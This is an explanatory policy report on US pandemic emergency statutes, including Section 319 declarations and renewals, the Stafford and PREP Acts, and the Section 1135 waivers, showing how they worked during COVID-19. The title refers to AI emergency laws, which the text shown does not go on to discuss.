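# US pandemic emergency statutes: how they worked in COVID-19 and what they suggest for AI emergency laws

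## What an emergency statute written in advance does

US officials respond to a pandemic mostly with powers that legislatures wrote into law years earlier. When COVID-19 reached the country in January 2020, four bodies of emergency law were already in place: Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the Stafford Act, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act), and state laws, some of which follow a 2001 template, the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act. Officials used them to suspend ordinary rules, send disaster money to every state, protect vaccine makers and health workers from lawsuits, and close businesses.

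The main reason to write emergency laws in advance is speed. A legislature can take weeks to agree on a bill, and an outbreak may double several times in that period. Lawmakers can also debate limits more calmly before a crisis. But they have to describe an event they have not yet seen, and they usually do so in broad terms.

Presidents need these laws for a further reason. Article II of the Constitution, which creates the President's office, contains no general emergency power. The Supreme Court held in 1952, after President Truman had seized the country's steel mills, that a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. In an emergency, therefore, the President must generally look to Congress for authority, as Elsea, Sykes and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act*, explain. Some of the powers that Congress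 has granted are available every day. Others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*, "exist on a standby basis and remain dormant" until the President declares a national emergency. (The Congressional Research Service is the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.)

### From statute to expiry

A standby power is an authority written into law in advance that stays unused until an official makes a finding specified in the law. The statute sets a trigger, an official declares an emergency when it is met, and the declaration activates powers that later expire. Section 319 is a simple example.

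In an emergency statute, the legislature decides in advance who may act, what that person must find first, which powers follow and how long they last. Under Section 319, the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), who heads the federal health department, decides whether a public health emergency exists.

A statute's trigger is the set of conditions it requires before anyone may act. Title 42 of the U.S. Code currently requires the Secretary to find either that a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency, or that such an emergency "otherwise exists." Neither phrase specifies a number of deaths or a rate of spread. The American Action Forum's *Primer* on these emergencies points out that no law or rule sets a threshold of urgency or severity, so the Secretary has wide discretion. The Secretary must consult public health officials first, but only such officials "as may be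 necessary." A trigger this loose allows action on early evidence, but it also gives critics and courts little to measure the decision against.

A declaration is an official's formal finding that an emergency exists. The statute's emergency powers are unavailable until the official makes it, however severe the outbreak. Alex Azar, then HHS Secretary, declared a public health emergency for COVID-19 on January 31, 2020, and made it retroactive to January 27. The statute required him to notify Congress in writing within 48 hours, but he did not need its approval.

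Once an emergency is declared, Section 319 allows the Secretary to make grants, sign contracts and support investigations into the cause, treatment or prevention of a disease. Other federal laws that refer to the declaration allow the Secretary to waive a range of administrative requirements.

Finally, an emergency statute can make declarations expire. A Section 319 declaration lapses after 90 days, or sooner if the Secretary ends it, but the Secretary may renew it on the same facts. The COVID-19 declaration ended on May 11, 2023, more than three years after Azar made it. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to rein in presidential emergency powers, and an emergency under that act ends after a year unless the President renews it. Yet Elsea and colleagues counted 36 national emergencies in effect in July 2020, some of which presidents had kept going for decades. An expiry date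 requires an official to decide again at fixed intervals, which is a much weaker check than a new vote in Congress.

### Powers that wait and powers that start by themselves

*Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic*, another Congressional Research Service report (Lee, Lister and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes two legal effects a declaration can have. It can activate an authority, which officials may then choose whether to use, or trigger one, which takes effect automatically.

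One declaration can do both. When the President declares a major disaster under the Stafford Act, several forms of federal aid become available, and the President still has to choose among them; those are activated authorities. The same declaration automatically authorizes economic injury loans to certain businesses through the Small Business Administration, a triggered authority. (The vocabulary is slightly awkward, since the trigger comes before the declaration and a triggered authority after it. Not every writer keeps the terms apart, and Elsea and colleagues use "triggered" and "activated" more or less interchangeably.)

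After an emergency is declared, an official must make a second decision to use an activated authority, and can make it narrowly, late or never. Elsea and colleagues list 117 sections of the U.S. Code that a national emergency declaration potentially activates. For COVID-19, Lee and colleagues count one emergency authority that President Trump invoked in his proclamation of March 13, 2020, and seven more that he invoked in orders over the following five weeks. They included authorities to call up military reservists and postpone customs payments. A triggered authority takes effect without a second decision, which saves time but removes a chance to ask whether the measure suits the particular emergency.

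Congress can also make a separate law depend on how long an emergency declaration lasts. In 2020 it offered states extra money for Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance program for people with low incomes, on condition that they stop removing people from the program until the public health emergency ended. Ending the emergency would therefore also let states resume removing people from Medicaid.

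### Why states and the federal government hold different powers

No single American official could have ordered a national lockdown under these statutes, because the Constitution divides power over public health.

Each state holds what lawyers call the police power, a general authority to make rules for the health, safety and welfare of the people within its borders. A state can license doctors, require vaccinations for school, close restaurants or isolate the sick without needing a grant of power from the federal Constitution, although constitutional rights limit how far it may go.

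The federal government has no such general authority. It acts through powers listed in the Constitution, and the important ones for public health concern money, the national borders, and interstate and foreign commerce. Federal officials can therefore pay for a state's response and attach conditions to the money, decide which drugs and vaccines companies may sell across state lines, and stop or quarantine arriving travelers. According to the American Action Forum, the powers that the HHS Secretary can use without an emergency declaration include isolation, quarantine, and use of the national medical stockpile.

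Medical licensing illustrates the limits of a federal waiver. During an emergency, the HHS Secretary can waive the federal rule that doctors must hold a license in the state where they treat patients, but only for payment by federal programs such as Medicare, the insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. State law still determines whether a doctor from elsewhere may see patients there, as the American Action Forum notes. A hospital could therefore have federal permission to bill for a visiting doctor's work that state law still forbade.

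Congress can remove such a conflict through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. People no longer have to follow a state rule that Congress has validly preempted. Immunity protects a person or organization from legal liability, so people they injure cannot recover damages from them in court. Preemption and immunity often work together. For example, a patient injured by a careless nurse can ordinarily sue under state law, so a federal statute that makes the nurse immune has to displace that law. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022) describes the PREP Act in these terms.

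### The four statutes

Section 319 began as a modest funding law. Congress added it to the Public Health Service Act through Public Law 98-49 (1983), whose stated purpose was to fund research into the cause, treatment and prevention of public health emergencies, and which authorized a $30 million emergency fund. The 1983 text had no expiry date. Congress repealed and replaced that version in 2000, according to the notes to the U.S. Code (2011). The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Public health emergencies* shows that Congress added the 90-day limit and the 48-hour notice to Congress in June 2002, as part of a bioterrorism law that followed the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The HHS Secretary makes the declaration, which mainly allows the government to waive federal requirements and to spend money and move staff more quickly. It does not empower the Secretary to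 close schools or shops.

The Stafford Act, the general disaster law, became law on November 23, 1988, as an amendment of the Disaster Relief Act of 1974. It is the authority for most federal disaster response, according to the *Stafford Act* page of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the aid programs. Congress wanted to encourage states and localities to plan for disasters and buy insurance, and to help with their losses, according to the Center for Homeland Defense and Security's *Stafford Act* summary. The President declares either an "emergency" or a "major disaster," and can declare a major disaster only when a governor or a tribe's chief executive asks for it. *Federal Stafford Act Disaster Assistance* (Bea, 2010) says the declaration brings money and practical help for catastrophes that overwhelm state and local governments. Recipients include families, public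 agencies and certain nonprofit organizations. The declaration never expires, though the individual aid programs do.

The PREP Act limits lawsuits over medical products used in an emergency. President George W. Bush signed it on December 30, 2005, as part of a defense spending law, when health officials feared that avian influenza would start to spread among people. Congress had concluded that companies and health workers needed protection from liability if life-saving products were to reach the public quickly. The HHS Secretary must issue a separate declaration under the Act, because a Section 319 declaration does not bring it into force. A credible risk of a future emergency is enough to issue one. The Secretary's first declaration, in January 2007, covered a vaccine against the H5N1 strain of avian influenza before any H5N1 pandemic existed, according to the Congressional Research Service's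 *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation* (2010). A declaration gives immunity to those who make, distribute, plan for or administer the listed products, with one exception for a narrow kind of deliberate wrongdoing. Injured people may instead apply to a federal compensation fund, provided Congress has put money into it.

The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act is a draft for state legislatures and has no legal force of its own. The Center for Law and the Public's Health, a research center run jointly by Georgetown University and Johns Hopkins University, wrote it at the request of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lagay (2004) names the law professor Lawrence Gostin as the lead among seven authors. A first draft was ready on October 23, 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the center's *Model State Emergency Health Powers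 Act transmittal letter* (2001) introduced a second on December 21. Under the model act, a governor's emergency declaration brings compulsory powers over people and property, which declarations under the three federal statutes do not. CIDRAP's *Thompson presents model state legislation for public health emergencies* reported that Tommy Thompson, then HHS Secretary, told states they could adopt "any or all" of the final version. By 2002, according to the University of Washington School of Public Health (2002), legislators in 35 states had introduced bills based on the act and 19 states had enacted one. Those figures include bills that borrowed only part of the text, so they are not a count of states that adopted the compulsory powers.

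### Main dates, January 2020 to May 2023

| Date | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2020 | HHS Secretary Alex Azar declares a Section 319 emergency, effective from January 27 | Lee and colleagues |
| February 4, 2020 | Azar makes a separate finding that permits emergency use of certain medical products | Lee and colleagues |
| March 10, 2020 | Azar issues the PREP Act declaration, effective from February 4 | Congressional Research Service; Lee and colleagues |
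| March 13, 2020 | President Trump declares a national emergency, effective from March 1, and a nationwide Stafford Act emergency | Lee and colleagues |
| March 13, 2020 | Azar announces Medicare and Medicaid waivers, effective from March 1 | Lee and colleagues |
| March 16, 2020 | The Small Business Administration begins to issue disaster declarations for loans | Lee and colleagues |
| April 21, 2020 | Azar renews the Section 319 emergency for the first time | Lee and colleagues |
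| April 2020 to December 2021 | HHS amends the PREP Act declaration ten times | Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025) |
| May 9, 2023 | HHS extends some PREP Act immunity through December 31, 2024 | Congressional Research Service |
| May 11, 2023 | The Section 319 emergency ends | Congressional Research Service |

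## Declaring and renewing a public health emergency under Section 319

The emergency that Azar declared on January 31, 2020 would have expired after 90 days, but he and his successor, Xavier Becerra, renewed it 13 times, and it lasted more than three years. Section 319 required little of them each time.

### The text of Section 319

The broader of the two findings the Secretary can make is that a public health emergency "otherwise exists." The statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, gives significant outbreaks of infectious disease and bioterrorist attacks as examples, but secretaries have read the phrase more broadly. The official list of declarations, kept by HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), includes earthquakes in Puerto Rico, typhoons in Guam and, in August 2026, wildfires in Washington State.

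Section 319 does not name the officials the Secretary must consult first, or require the Secretary to follow or publish their advice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *Opioid Crisis* (2018) that the section specifies no further requirements or procedures.

The Secretary must notify Congress again within 48 hours after every renewal. The Secretary has to report the decision but doesn't have to give the evidence, the reasons or a plan for ending the emergency.

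The statute sets no maximum number of 90-day renewals, and it allows each one "on the basis of the same or additional facts." Read literally, it lets a Secretary extend an emergency indefinitely on the same evidence that justified the first declaration.

### What a declaration makes available

After a declaration, the Secretary "may take such action as may be appropriate." HHS reads this broad wording as allowing only actions consistent with the Secretary's other authorities, according to ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*. Most of a declaration's practical effect therefore comes from narrower provisions, in Section 319 and elsewhere in federal law, that refer to a public health emergency. GAO counted 17 of these authorities in 2018, including some that do not need a formal declaration. HHS had never used several of the 17.

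| Authority | What it allows | Latest use in an emergency, as of July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health Emergency Fund | Spending on immediate needs | Hantavirus outbreak, 1993 |
| Dislocated worker grants | Temporary jobs and training after a disaster | Zika, 2016 |
| HIV/AIDS program waivers | Relief from program rules that would interrupt care | Hurricanes Irma and Maria, 2017 |
| Drug-tracing exemption | Distribution of prescription drugs without certain tracking rules | Hurricane Maria, 2017 |
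| Expedited research | Faster review of grant applications on the disease | Opioids, 2017 |
| Paperwork waiver | Voluntary surveys without the usual federal review | Opioids, 2018 |
| Telemedicine prescribing | Prescription of controlled drugs without an examination in person | Never |
| Staff reassignment | Transfer of federally funded state and local health workers to the emergency | Never |
| Medicare drug payments | A different price basis when a drug becomes hard to obtain | Never |

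Nearly all of these are activated authorities, which officials can choose whether to use. The drug-tracing exemption is a triggered authority, because federal law automatically lifts the tracking rules while the emergency lasts. The research provision also leaves little choice, because it requires the Secretary to speed up reviews.

In 2022, Congress also allowed the Secretary to hire people without the ordinary competitive process, up to 400 to meet critical needs and 100 to relieve severe shortages. The Secretary can use this power only in a fiscal year in which he or she declares a new emergency, and renewing an existing one does not count.

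This list omits several powers that people associate with COVID-19. The main Medicare and Medicaid waivers also require a presidential declaration, and PREP Act immunity depends on a separate finding by the Secretary. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As* explains that, even without any declaration, the Secretary can help states suppress communicable diseases, fund research into their causes and treatment, and send federal medical teams.

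### An emergency fund with $57,000 in it

The Public Health Emergency Fund, which Congress created in 1983, is supposed to let HHS act before Congress can appropriate new money. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found about $57,000 in it. Congress last added money to the fund, and HHS last drew on it, in 1993. Current and former officials told GAO that the balance was too small to be useful. The fund held about the same amount in 2018, so it was effectively empty when COVID-19 arrived.

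Some members of Congress had tried to refill the Public Health Emergency Fund. One bill would have added $5 billion. Another would have amended Section 319 to provide money when an emergency was declared for an infectious outbreak, a bioterrorist attack or a disaster. Congress had enacted neither appropriation when GAO reported in August 2023.

Without a working fund, officials may have to find money elsewhere after a declaration. During the 2016 Zika outbreak, HHS redirected funds that Congress had provided for Ebola to vaccine development and protection of the blood supply, and officials told GAO that arranging this took time. Congress responded in 2018 by creating a second reserve, the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, for the CDC alone. It received $50 million in its first year. The Secretary can release the money by declaring an infectious disease emergency or, without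 a declaration, by finding that one could be imminent and could threaten national security or Americans' health.

### January to March 2020

The Secretary used that second route for COVID-19. On January 22, 2020, nine days before the Section 319 declaration, he determined that the disease had the potential to imminently become an emergency. The CDC could then spend from the reserve fund on airport screening, quarantine for contacts of confirmed cases, and laboratory equipment. It eventually committed $104.4 million from the fund to the COVID-19 response.

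The first federal money was already available when Azar declared a public health emergency on January 31, a day after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. In the first six weeks of 2020, the virus reached 20 countries beyond China.

The large federal measures came later. Congress passed its first relief act in early March, about five weeks after Azar's declaration, and put $300 million into the CDC's reserve fund. A second act later that month added another $300 million. President Trump's national emergency, the Stafford Act emergency, and the Medicare and Medicaid waivers all date from March 13, six weeks after the declaration.

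The January 31 declaration had some legal value in that interval, because it was one of the two declarations that Azar needed to issue the March 13 waivers. But it did not require anyone to prepare the waivers earlier, and it could not provide money that Congress had not appropriated. A Secretary can therefore satisfy Section 319 while doing very little about the disease.

### Thirteen renewals

ASPR lists the renewals of the COVID-19 emergency on these dates:

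| Year | Renewals |
|---|---|
| 2020 | April 21, July 23, October 2 |
| 2021 | January 7, April 15, July 19, October 15 |
| 2022 | January 14, April 12, July 15, October 13 |
| 2023 | January 11, February 9 |

Azar signed the first four, and Becerra signed them from April 2021. The documents are very short. The operative text of Becerra (2022), *Renewal of Determination That A Public Health Emergency Exists*, is a single sentence. In it, Becerra cites the "continued consequences" of the pandemic, states that he consulted public health officials "as necessary," and lists the dates of the earlier renewals. He gives no figures for infections, deaths or hospital beds, and does not state what would have to change before he let the emergency end. The statute required none of this. HHS may well have studied such figures internally, but a member of Congress could not have learned from the notice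 whether it had.

By 2021, HHS no longer treated each renewal as an open question. On January 22, 2021, acting Secretary Norris Cochran wrote to governors that the emergency would probably remain in place all year. According to Lee and colleagues, he also promised states 60 days' notice before HHS ended the emergency or let it expire. HHS renewed it three more times that year, as his letter had suggested it would.

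Because HHS had promised governors notice, it now had to warn them within the first 30 days of a 90-day term if it meant to let the term expire on schedule. If no warning came by then, states could assume another renewal. This helped people plan budgets and staffing around the end date, but it also forced HHS to decide two months before the legal deadline, when officials knew less about the outbreak than they would at the deadline.

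The last renewal, on February 9, 2023, came only 29 days after the previous one, and the emergency ended about three months later, on May 11. Congress had no part in choosing that date, but it helped end the separate national emergency a month earlier. President Biden had expected both emergencies to end on May 11. He signed a joint resolution that terminated the national emergency on April 10, according to *Status of the following COVID executive declarations and determinations*, a page from NAFSA, the association of international educators.

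### Benefits that depended on the declaration

Congress itself had made the health emergency difficult to end. In 2020 and 2021 it enacted six pandemic relief acts, and many of their provisions tied how long a benefit would last to one of the federal emergency declarations. Lee and colleagues mention unemployment insurance and Medicare and Medicaid payments among the programs with such provisions. In March 2020 nobody knew how long the pandemic would last, and tying benefits to a declaration meant Congress did not have to guess.

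Medicaid was the most important case. At first, states that took the extra federal money had to keep people enrolled until the Section 319 emergency ended, so whether a low-income person could lose coverage depended partly on a finding about an infectious disease.

Smaller arrangements also depended on the emergency finding. The first relief act allowed Medicare to waive some limits on telehealth, meaning care by phone or video, for as long as the health emergency lasted, without the presidential declaration that such waivers normally need. A March 2020 law required every laboratory that tested for COVID-19 to report its results to the Secretary until the emergency ended, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Officials would want those results when deciding whether to end the emergency, but ending it would also end the laboratories' legal duty to report them.

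Section 319 does not let the Secretary end an emergency for one purpose and keep it for another. Under the statute, the Secretary decides whether an emergency exists, but by 2021 the practical decision was whether to end the states' extra Medicaid money and a long list of temporary rules at about the same time. An official could believe that the worst had passed and still think it reckless to withdraw everything at once, so it is not surprising that the Secretary kept renewing the emergency.

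### The opioid emergency

However, linked benefits cannot be the whole explanation, because HHS has renewed its opioid emergency far more often. More than 42,000 people died from overdoses involving opioids in 2016, and on October 26, 2017, President Trump directed the acting HHS Secretary to declare the emergency. HHS had renewed it 35 times by June 4, 2026.

GAO examined the first nine months of the opioid emergency and found that the government had used three of the 17 available authorities. HHS waived paperwork rules to quickly survey more than 13,000 medical providers about buprenorphine, a drug that treats opioid addiction. It also skipped the public notice period for Medicaid projects in Louisiana and New Hampshire. The National Institutes of Health sped up research funding. These administrative shortcuts were useful but modest relative to the size of the opioid crisis.

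Officials gave GAO several reasons for not using the other 14. They considered five irrelevant because those were suited to a short emergency or one that had damaged buildings and equipment. For three more, no state or other eligible body had asked to use them. The emergency fund was also of no help, and HHS had not asked Congress to put money into it for opioids.

In April 2018 the HHS agency responsible for substance abuse recommended renewing the opioid emergency, citing recent evidence that included a rise of almost 30 percent over a year in emergency department visits for opioid overdoses. It also argued that renewal would give HHS more time to consider how it might use the emergency powers. That is an odd reason to give six months into an emergency, because the usual argument for standby powers is that officials need them immediately. Agency officials added that the declaration underlined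 the urgency of work already under way at every level of government. A declaration that serves partly as a public signal is awkward to withdraw while people are still dying, regardless of how much officials use its powers.

There is a practical case for keeping the opioid emergency in place. The National Association of Counties' *HHS renews Public Health Emergency Declaration to address national opioid crisis* points to the easier rules on drug distribution and telemedicine that continue with each renewal, and to the burden on counties that run emergency rooms, crisis units and jails. But a need that has lasted more than eight years is no longer temporary, and Congress could write those rules into permanent law. Pacific Standard's *One Year After Trump Declared Opioid Addiction a Public-Health Emergency, What's Changed?* reported that the health policy researcher Rebecca Haffajee wanted the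 government to do more with the declaration, such as bargaining for cheaper naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, but was already worried about keeping the emergency open too long.

### Does a 90-day term restrain officials?

One argument for the short term is that the emergency ends if the Secretary does nothing. To keep it going, the Secretary has to sign a renewal every three months and notify Congress within two days. Without that rule, an emergency could persist simply because no one had thought to end it.

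Much of the record supports this. GAO counted 40 public health emergencies between August 2005 and November 2022, and most of the storm and wildfire declarations on ASPR's list show no renewal. HHS renewed the 2022 mpox emergency only once, and renewed the emergency over Zika in Puerto Rico three times before letting it expire. The deadline can also prompt real analysis. The opioid recommendation of April 2018, for example, included new data on overdoses.

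However, the official who reviews the emergency is the one who declared it, or a successor in the same office. The law does not require new evidence or published reasons, and no outside body has to agree. The good example from April 2018 did not set a pattern. Three months later the Secretary renewed the opioid emergency again, citing its "continued consequences," the same phrase used in Becerra's COVID-19 renewal four years later.

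The 90-day limit works well for emergencies like hurricanes, mainly because nobody has much reason to resist it. Once the hurricane passes, the special rules lose their purpose and the declaration lapses without argument. A limit matters more in emergencies like COVID-19 and the opioid crisis, but it did little to restrain officials in those cases, where letting the declaration lapse would have taken benefits away from people or looked like a claim that the crisis was over.

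Giving Congress a larger role would not necessarily solve this. The National Emergencies Act directs each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending a national emergency, but Elsea and colleagues found that Congress had never done so under that deadline before 2019. Congress has also readily granted extensions itself. The staff reassignment power in Section 319 expires unless a new law extends it, and Congress extended it eight times between 2023 and 2026, sometimes by less than two months. The power now expires on December 31, 2026.

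Under that same power, the rule for renewing a reassignment is more demanding than the rule for renewing the emergency itself. A reassignment lasts 30 days. To extend it, the governor or tribal organization that requested it must apply again and give the same assurances, including that the existing public health workforce cannot cope. Whoever wants more time therefore has to justify it to someone else. It is hard to say whether this would restrain officials in a long emergency or just discourage them from using the power at all, because HHS had never used it by July 2018, five years after Congress created it.

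## How the federal declarations of early 2020 fitted together

By mid-March 2020, three federal officials had made six kinds of declaration about COVID-19. Azar found three times that COVID-19 was a public health emergency, each time under a different statute with a different legal effect. The other declarations came from President Trump and Jovita Carranza, who headed the Small Business Administration (SBA).

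Congress wrote these statutes over several decades for different problems, and each gives one official a limited set of powers. The pandemic raised most of those problems at once, and no single declaration covered them all. Hospitals needed relief from ordinary rules, laboratories needed permission to use new tests, states needed disaster money, and small businesses needed loans.

| Declaration | Who made it | What it made available | How it ends |
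|---|---|---|---|
| Section 319 emergency, January 31 | HHS Secretary | Quicker grants and contracts, and waivers of some administrative rules | After 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, or earlier if the Secretary ends it |
| Emergency-use determination, February 4 | HHS Secretary | Use of tests, drugs and vaccines before formal approval | Separately from the Section 319 emergency |
| PREP Act declaration, March 10 | HHS Secretary | Immunity from lawsuits over listed medical products | On dates that the Secretary sets and can extend |
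| National emergency, March 13 | President | Standby powers that the President names | After a year unless the President continues it, or earlier by proclamation or joint resolution |
| Stafford Act emergency, March 13 | President | Federal disaster aid | The declaration does not expire, but each aid program does |
| SBA disaster declarations, from March 16 | SBA Administrator | Loans to small businesses and nonprofits | Applications close on a set date, eventually December 31, 2021 |

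The phrase "public health emergency" has no single meaning in federal law. Lee and colleagues note that some statutes use it for a Section 319 emergency and others for a separate finding. Azar made one such separate finding on February 4, under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. He determined that the outbreak had significant potential to affect national security, which allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize emergency use of products it had not yet approved. Those authorizations were not due to expire when the Section 319 emergency ended in May 2023, according to Well+Good's *Here's How the End of the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency Could Affect*.

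Trump's two declarations, a national emergency and a Stafford Act emergency, were also independent of each other. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19* explains that neither activates the other's powers, and that no President appears to have declared both nationwide for the same threat before. The national emergency provided no money of its own, while the Stafford Act emergency drew on a standing disaster fund. Trump's national emergency proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency Concerning the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Outbreak* (2020), cites Azar's declaration of January 31 but did not legally depend on it.

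The SBA declarations were useful for the shortest time. Ordinarily a governor can request one after certifying that at least five small businesses have suffered substantial economic injury. The first relief act, which became law on March 6, treated the pandemic as a disaster so governors could request declarations for it. Eleven days after Carranza started issuing them, the CARES Act, a much larger relief law, superseded them by making businesses in every state eligible for loans through the President's Stafford Act emergency. The loans could normally reach $2 million, but because of heavy demand the SBA at one point limited them to $15,000. The cap was $500,000 in June 2021.

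### How a hospital got permission for a 26th bed

The hospital waivers of March 2020 show how the declarations depended on one another. Azar issued them under Section 1135 of the Social Security Act, which allows waivers of rules in Medicare, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program.

Medicare has separate rules for critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural. To participate, these hospitals must have no more than 25 beds and limit stays to 96 hours. In an outbreak, their managers may have to choose between turning a patient away and breaking a condition of the hospital's Medicare payments.

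Azar's declaration of January 31 met one of the two legal requirements for lifting the 25-bed limit. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to waive requirements during national emergencies*, the Secretary can generally waive rules only during an "emergency period," when a Section 319 emergency and a presidential declaration under either the National Emergencies Act or the Stafford Act are both in effect. The President made no such declaration for six weeks, so Azar could not lift the limit under Section 1135 during that time.

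Trump's declaration of a national emergency on March 13 met the other half of Section 1135's requirement. The National Emergencies Act requires a President to specify the powers that officials will use, and Trump told Congress that he was invoking Section 1135. Azar invoked it the same day. He also had to give Congress at least two days' notice, listing the rules, health care providers, area and period that the waiver would cover. His waiver took effect at 6 p.m. on March 15, according to the National Law Review's *HHS Issues Section 1135 Waiver, and CMS Issues Blanket Waivers* (2020). The notice requirement probably explains the delay.

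The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs both programs, then had to decide which hospital rules to lift, and it moved faster than the formal timetable. Nixon Peabody's *Section 1135 waivers and COVID-19* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, records that CMS issued several blanket waivers within hours of the proclamation. A blanket waiver covers every provider of a given type, so no hospital has to apply. The 25-bed and 96-hour limits were among the first rules on the list, according to Hooper Lundy's *Section 1135 Waivers Issued Following President's Emergency Declaration*. The American Hospital Association (2020) thanked Azar on March 16 and asked him to suspend more rules.

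From then on, the hospital could add beds and still collect its Medicare payments, provided it acted in good faith. CMS's *COVID-19 Emergency Declaration Blanket Waivers for Health Care Providers* dates this permission back to March 1. The Secretary may backdate a waiver only as far as the start of the emergency period, which required both declarations. The Section 319 emergency ran from January 27 and Trump had dated the national emergency from March 1, so the period began on March 1. The waiver therefore covered a hospital that opened a 26th bed on March 5, but not one that opened it on February 25.

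Backdating a waiver protects a hospital that has already broken the rule, but it does little for one still deciding whether to comply. On March 5, managers could not have known that a waiver was coming, so cautious ones would have kept to 25 beds.

Under section 1135, a waiver ends when either of the underlying declarations ends, or after 60 days unless the Secretary extends it. Azar's waiver of certain patient privacy rules could last no more than 72 hours after a hospital put its disaster protocol into operation. Within a year after the emergency ends, the Secretary must send Congress an evaluation of how the waivers were used.

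### The exception for telehealth

Congress had already dropped the requirement for two emergency declarations in the case of telehealth. Medicare generally paid for telehealth only under strict conditions, and patients might have to travel to an approved site and use particular equipment. The act of March 6 allowed the Secretary to waive those conditions so that patients could consult a doctor from home, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 1135 Waivers and COVID-19* (2020) notes that the law did not restrict this to treatment for COVID-19. Because the Section 319 emergency was already in force, Azar could legally relax the telehealth rules a week before he could relax the rules on hospital beds.

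The exception covers only Azar's declaration of January 31, 2020, which it cites by date and title, and renewals of that declaration. In a different pandemic, the Secretary would again need a presidential declaration to waive the telehealth rules under Section 1135, unless Congress had changed the law.

Congress also had to correct the March 6 version, which applied only if the practitioner or someone in the same practice had treated the patient under Medicare in the previous three years. Congress reworded that condition on March 18 and removed it on March 27. In 2021 it added a similar exception for ambulance crews who answered a 911 call but, because of pandemic protocols, did not take the patient to a hospital.

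Congress passed three laws in three weeks, which somewhat weakens the argument that legislatures must settle every emergency power in advance. But it was amending a waiver system that had existed since 2002, and creating one in March 2020 would have been much harder.

### Checks on the President's national emergency

The National Emergencies Act does not define a national emergency, so its checks are procedural. The President must specify the powers to be used, publish the proclamation, send it to Congress and report every six months on what the government has spent because of the emergency. The list of powers specified for COVID-19 was fairly modest. Four of the seven that Trump added after March 13 concerned the Coast Guard, including authority to recall its retired officers.

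Under the 1976 act, the two houses of Congress could originally end a national emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that legislative vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional, and in 1985 Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Elsea and colleagues conclude that ending an emergency against the President's wishes would probably take a two-thirds vote in each house.

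The other main check is annual continuation, which requires the President to publish a notice in the 90 days before the emergency's anniversary. President Biden did so in February of 2021, 2022 and 2023. In the first notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency Concerning the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID–19) Pandemic* (2021), he wrote that the pandemic still posed a significant risk to public health and safety, and he repeated that sentence in the 2022 notice of the same title. In the 2023 *Federal Register* notice, he wrote instead that the response was in "a different phase" and that the country needed an orderly transition, so he was now continuing the emergency to allow time to end it.

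On January 30, 2023, Biden announced that the emergencies would end in May. The next day, the House passed a bill to terminate the Section 319 emergency immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023). Shortly afterwards it passed a joint resolution to end the national emergency as well. Network for Public Health Law's *COVID-19 National Public Health Emergency Termination* (2023) reports that the Senate agreed to the joint resolution in March and that Biden signed it on April 10, which ended the national emergency at once. The Section 319 bill did not become law, and that emergency ran for another month, as HHS had planned.

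Congress used the joint resolution successfully, but Biden had already decided to end the emergency, and the resolution ended it 31 days sooner. This is weak evidence about whether Congress could end an emergency that a President was determined to keep.

How a national emergency ends can also matter legally. If a proclamation or a joint resolution terminates it, unfinished government actions and rights that people have already acquired survive. Lee and colleagues read the act as giving no such protection when an emergency lapses because the President published no continuation notice.

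### Separate powers and mismatched dates

Separate declarations limited what any one official could do. Carranza could authorize loans but not suspend a hospital rule, and Azar could protect vaccine makers from lawsuits but not call up military reservists. If either had misjudged the outbreak or abused a declaration, the damage would have stayed within one area of law.

The double requirement in Section 1135 is a weaker restraint than it looks, because the Secretary works for the President and neither needs approval from Congress or a court. It is better understood as a test of how serious the emergency is. Hospital rules exist partly to protect patients, so it makes some sense to keep them until the President has also judged the emergency serious enough to declare. In 2020, this meant that the Secretary had to wait six weeks before lifting the 25-bed limit. The telehealth exception suggests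 that Congress did not think the second declaration was worth waiting for in every case.

The different dates also caused administrative problems. In CMS's waiver list of April 15, 2020, most waivers start on March 1, but a change in payments to long-term care hospitals starts on January 27 because the CARES Act tied it to the Section 319 emergency alone. CMS had to reprocess claims it received before April 21.

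End dates were harder to follow. In March 2020, CMS announced that states' Medicaid waivers would end with the public health emergency (CMS 2020), while Nixon Peabody advised clients that the blanket waivers would last as long as the national emergency. In its list of the blanket waivers, CMS wrote that they run to the end of "the emergency declaration" but didn't specify which one. These differences did not matter in practice while every declaration was in force, but from April 10 to May 11, 2023, there was a public health emergency and no national emergency. The hospital waivers still had a plausible legal basis that month, since Section 1135 allows a Stafford Act declaration in place of a national emergency, and the Stafford Act declarations were still in force. However, Azar had cited the national emergency when he issued the waivers.

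A month before the Section 319 emergency ended, the Congressional Research Service warned that it might be difficult to determine how its end would affect a particular waiver or program. Some measures depended on that declaration, while others depended on available funding, another declaration or an agency's reading of its own powers. Some had expiry dates unconnected to any declaration, according to *What Happens When COVID-19 Emergency Declarations End?* by KFF, a health policy research organization.

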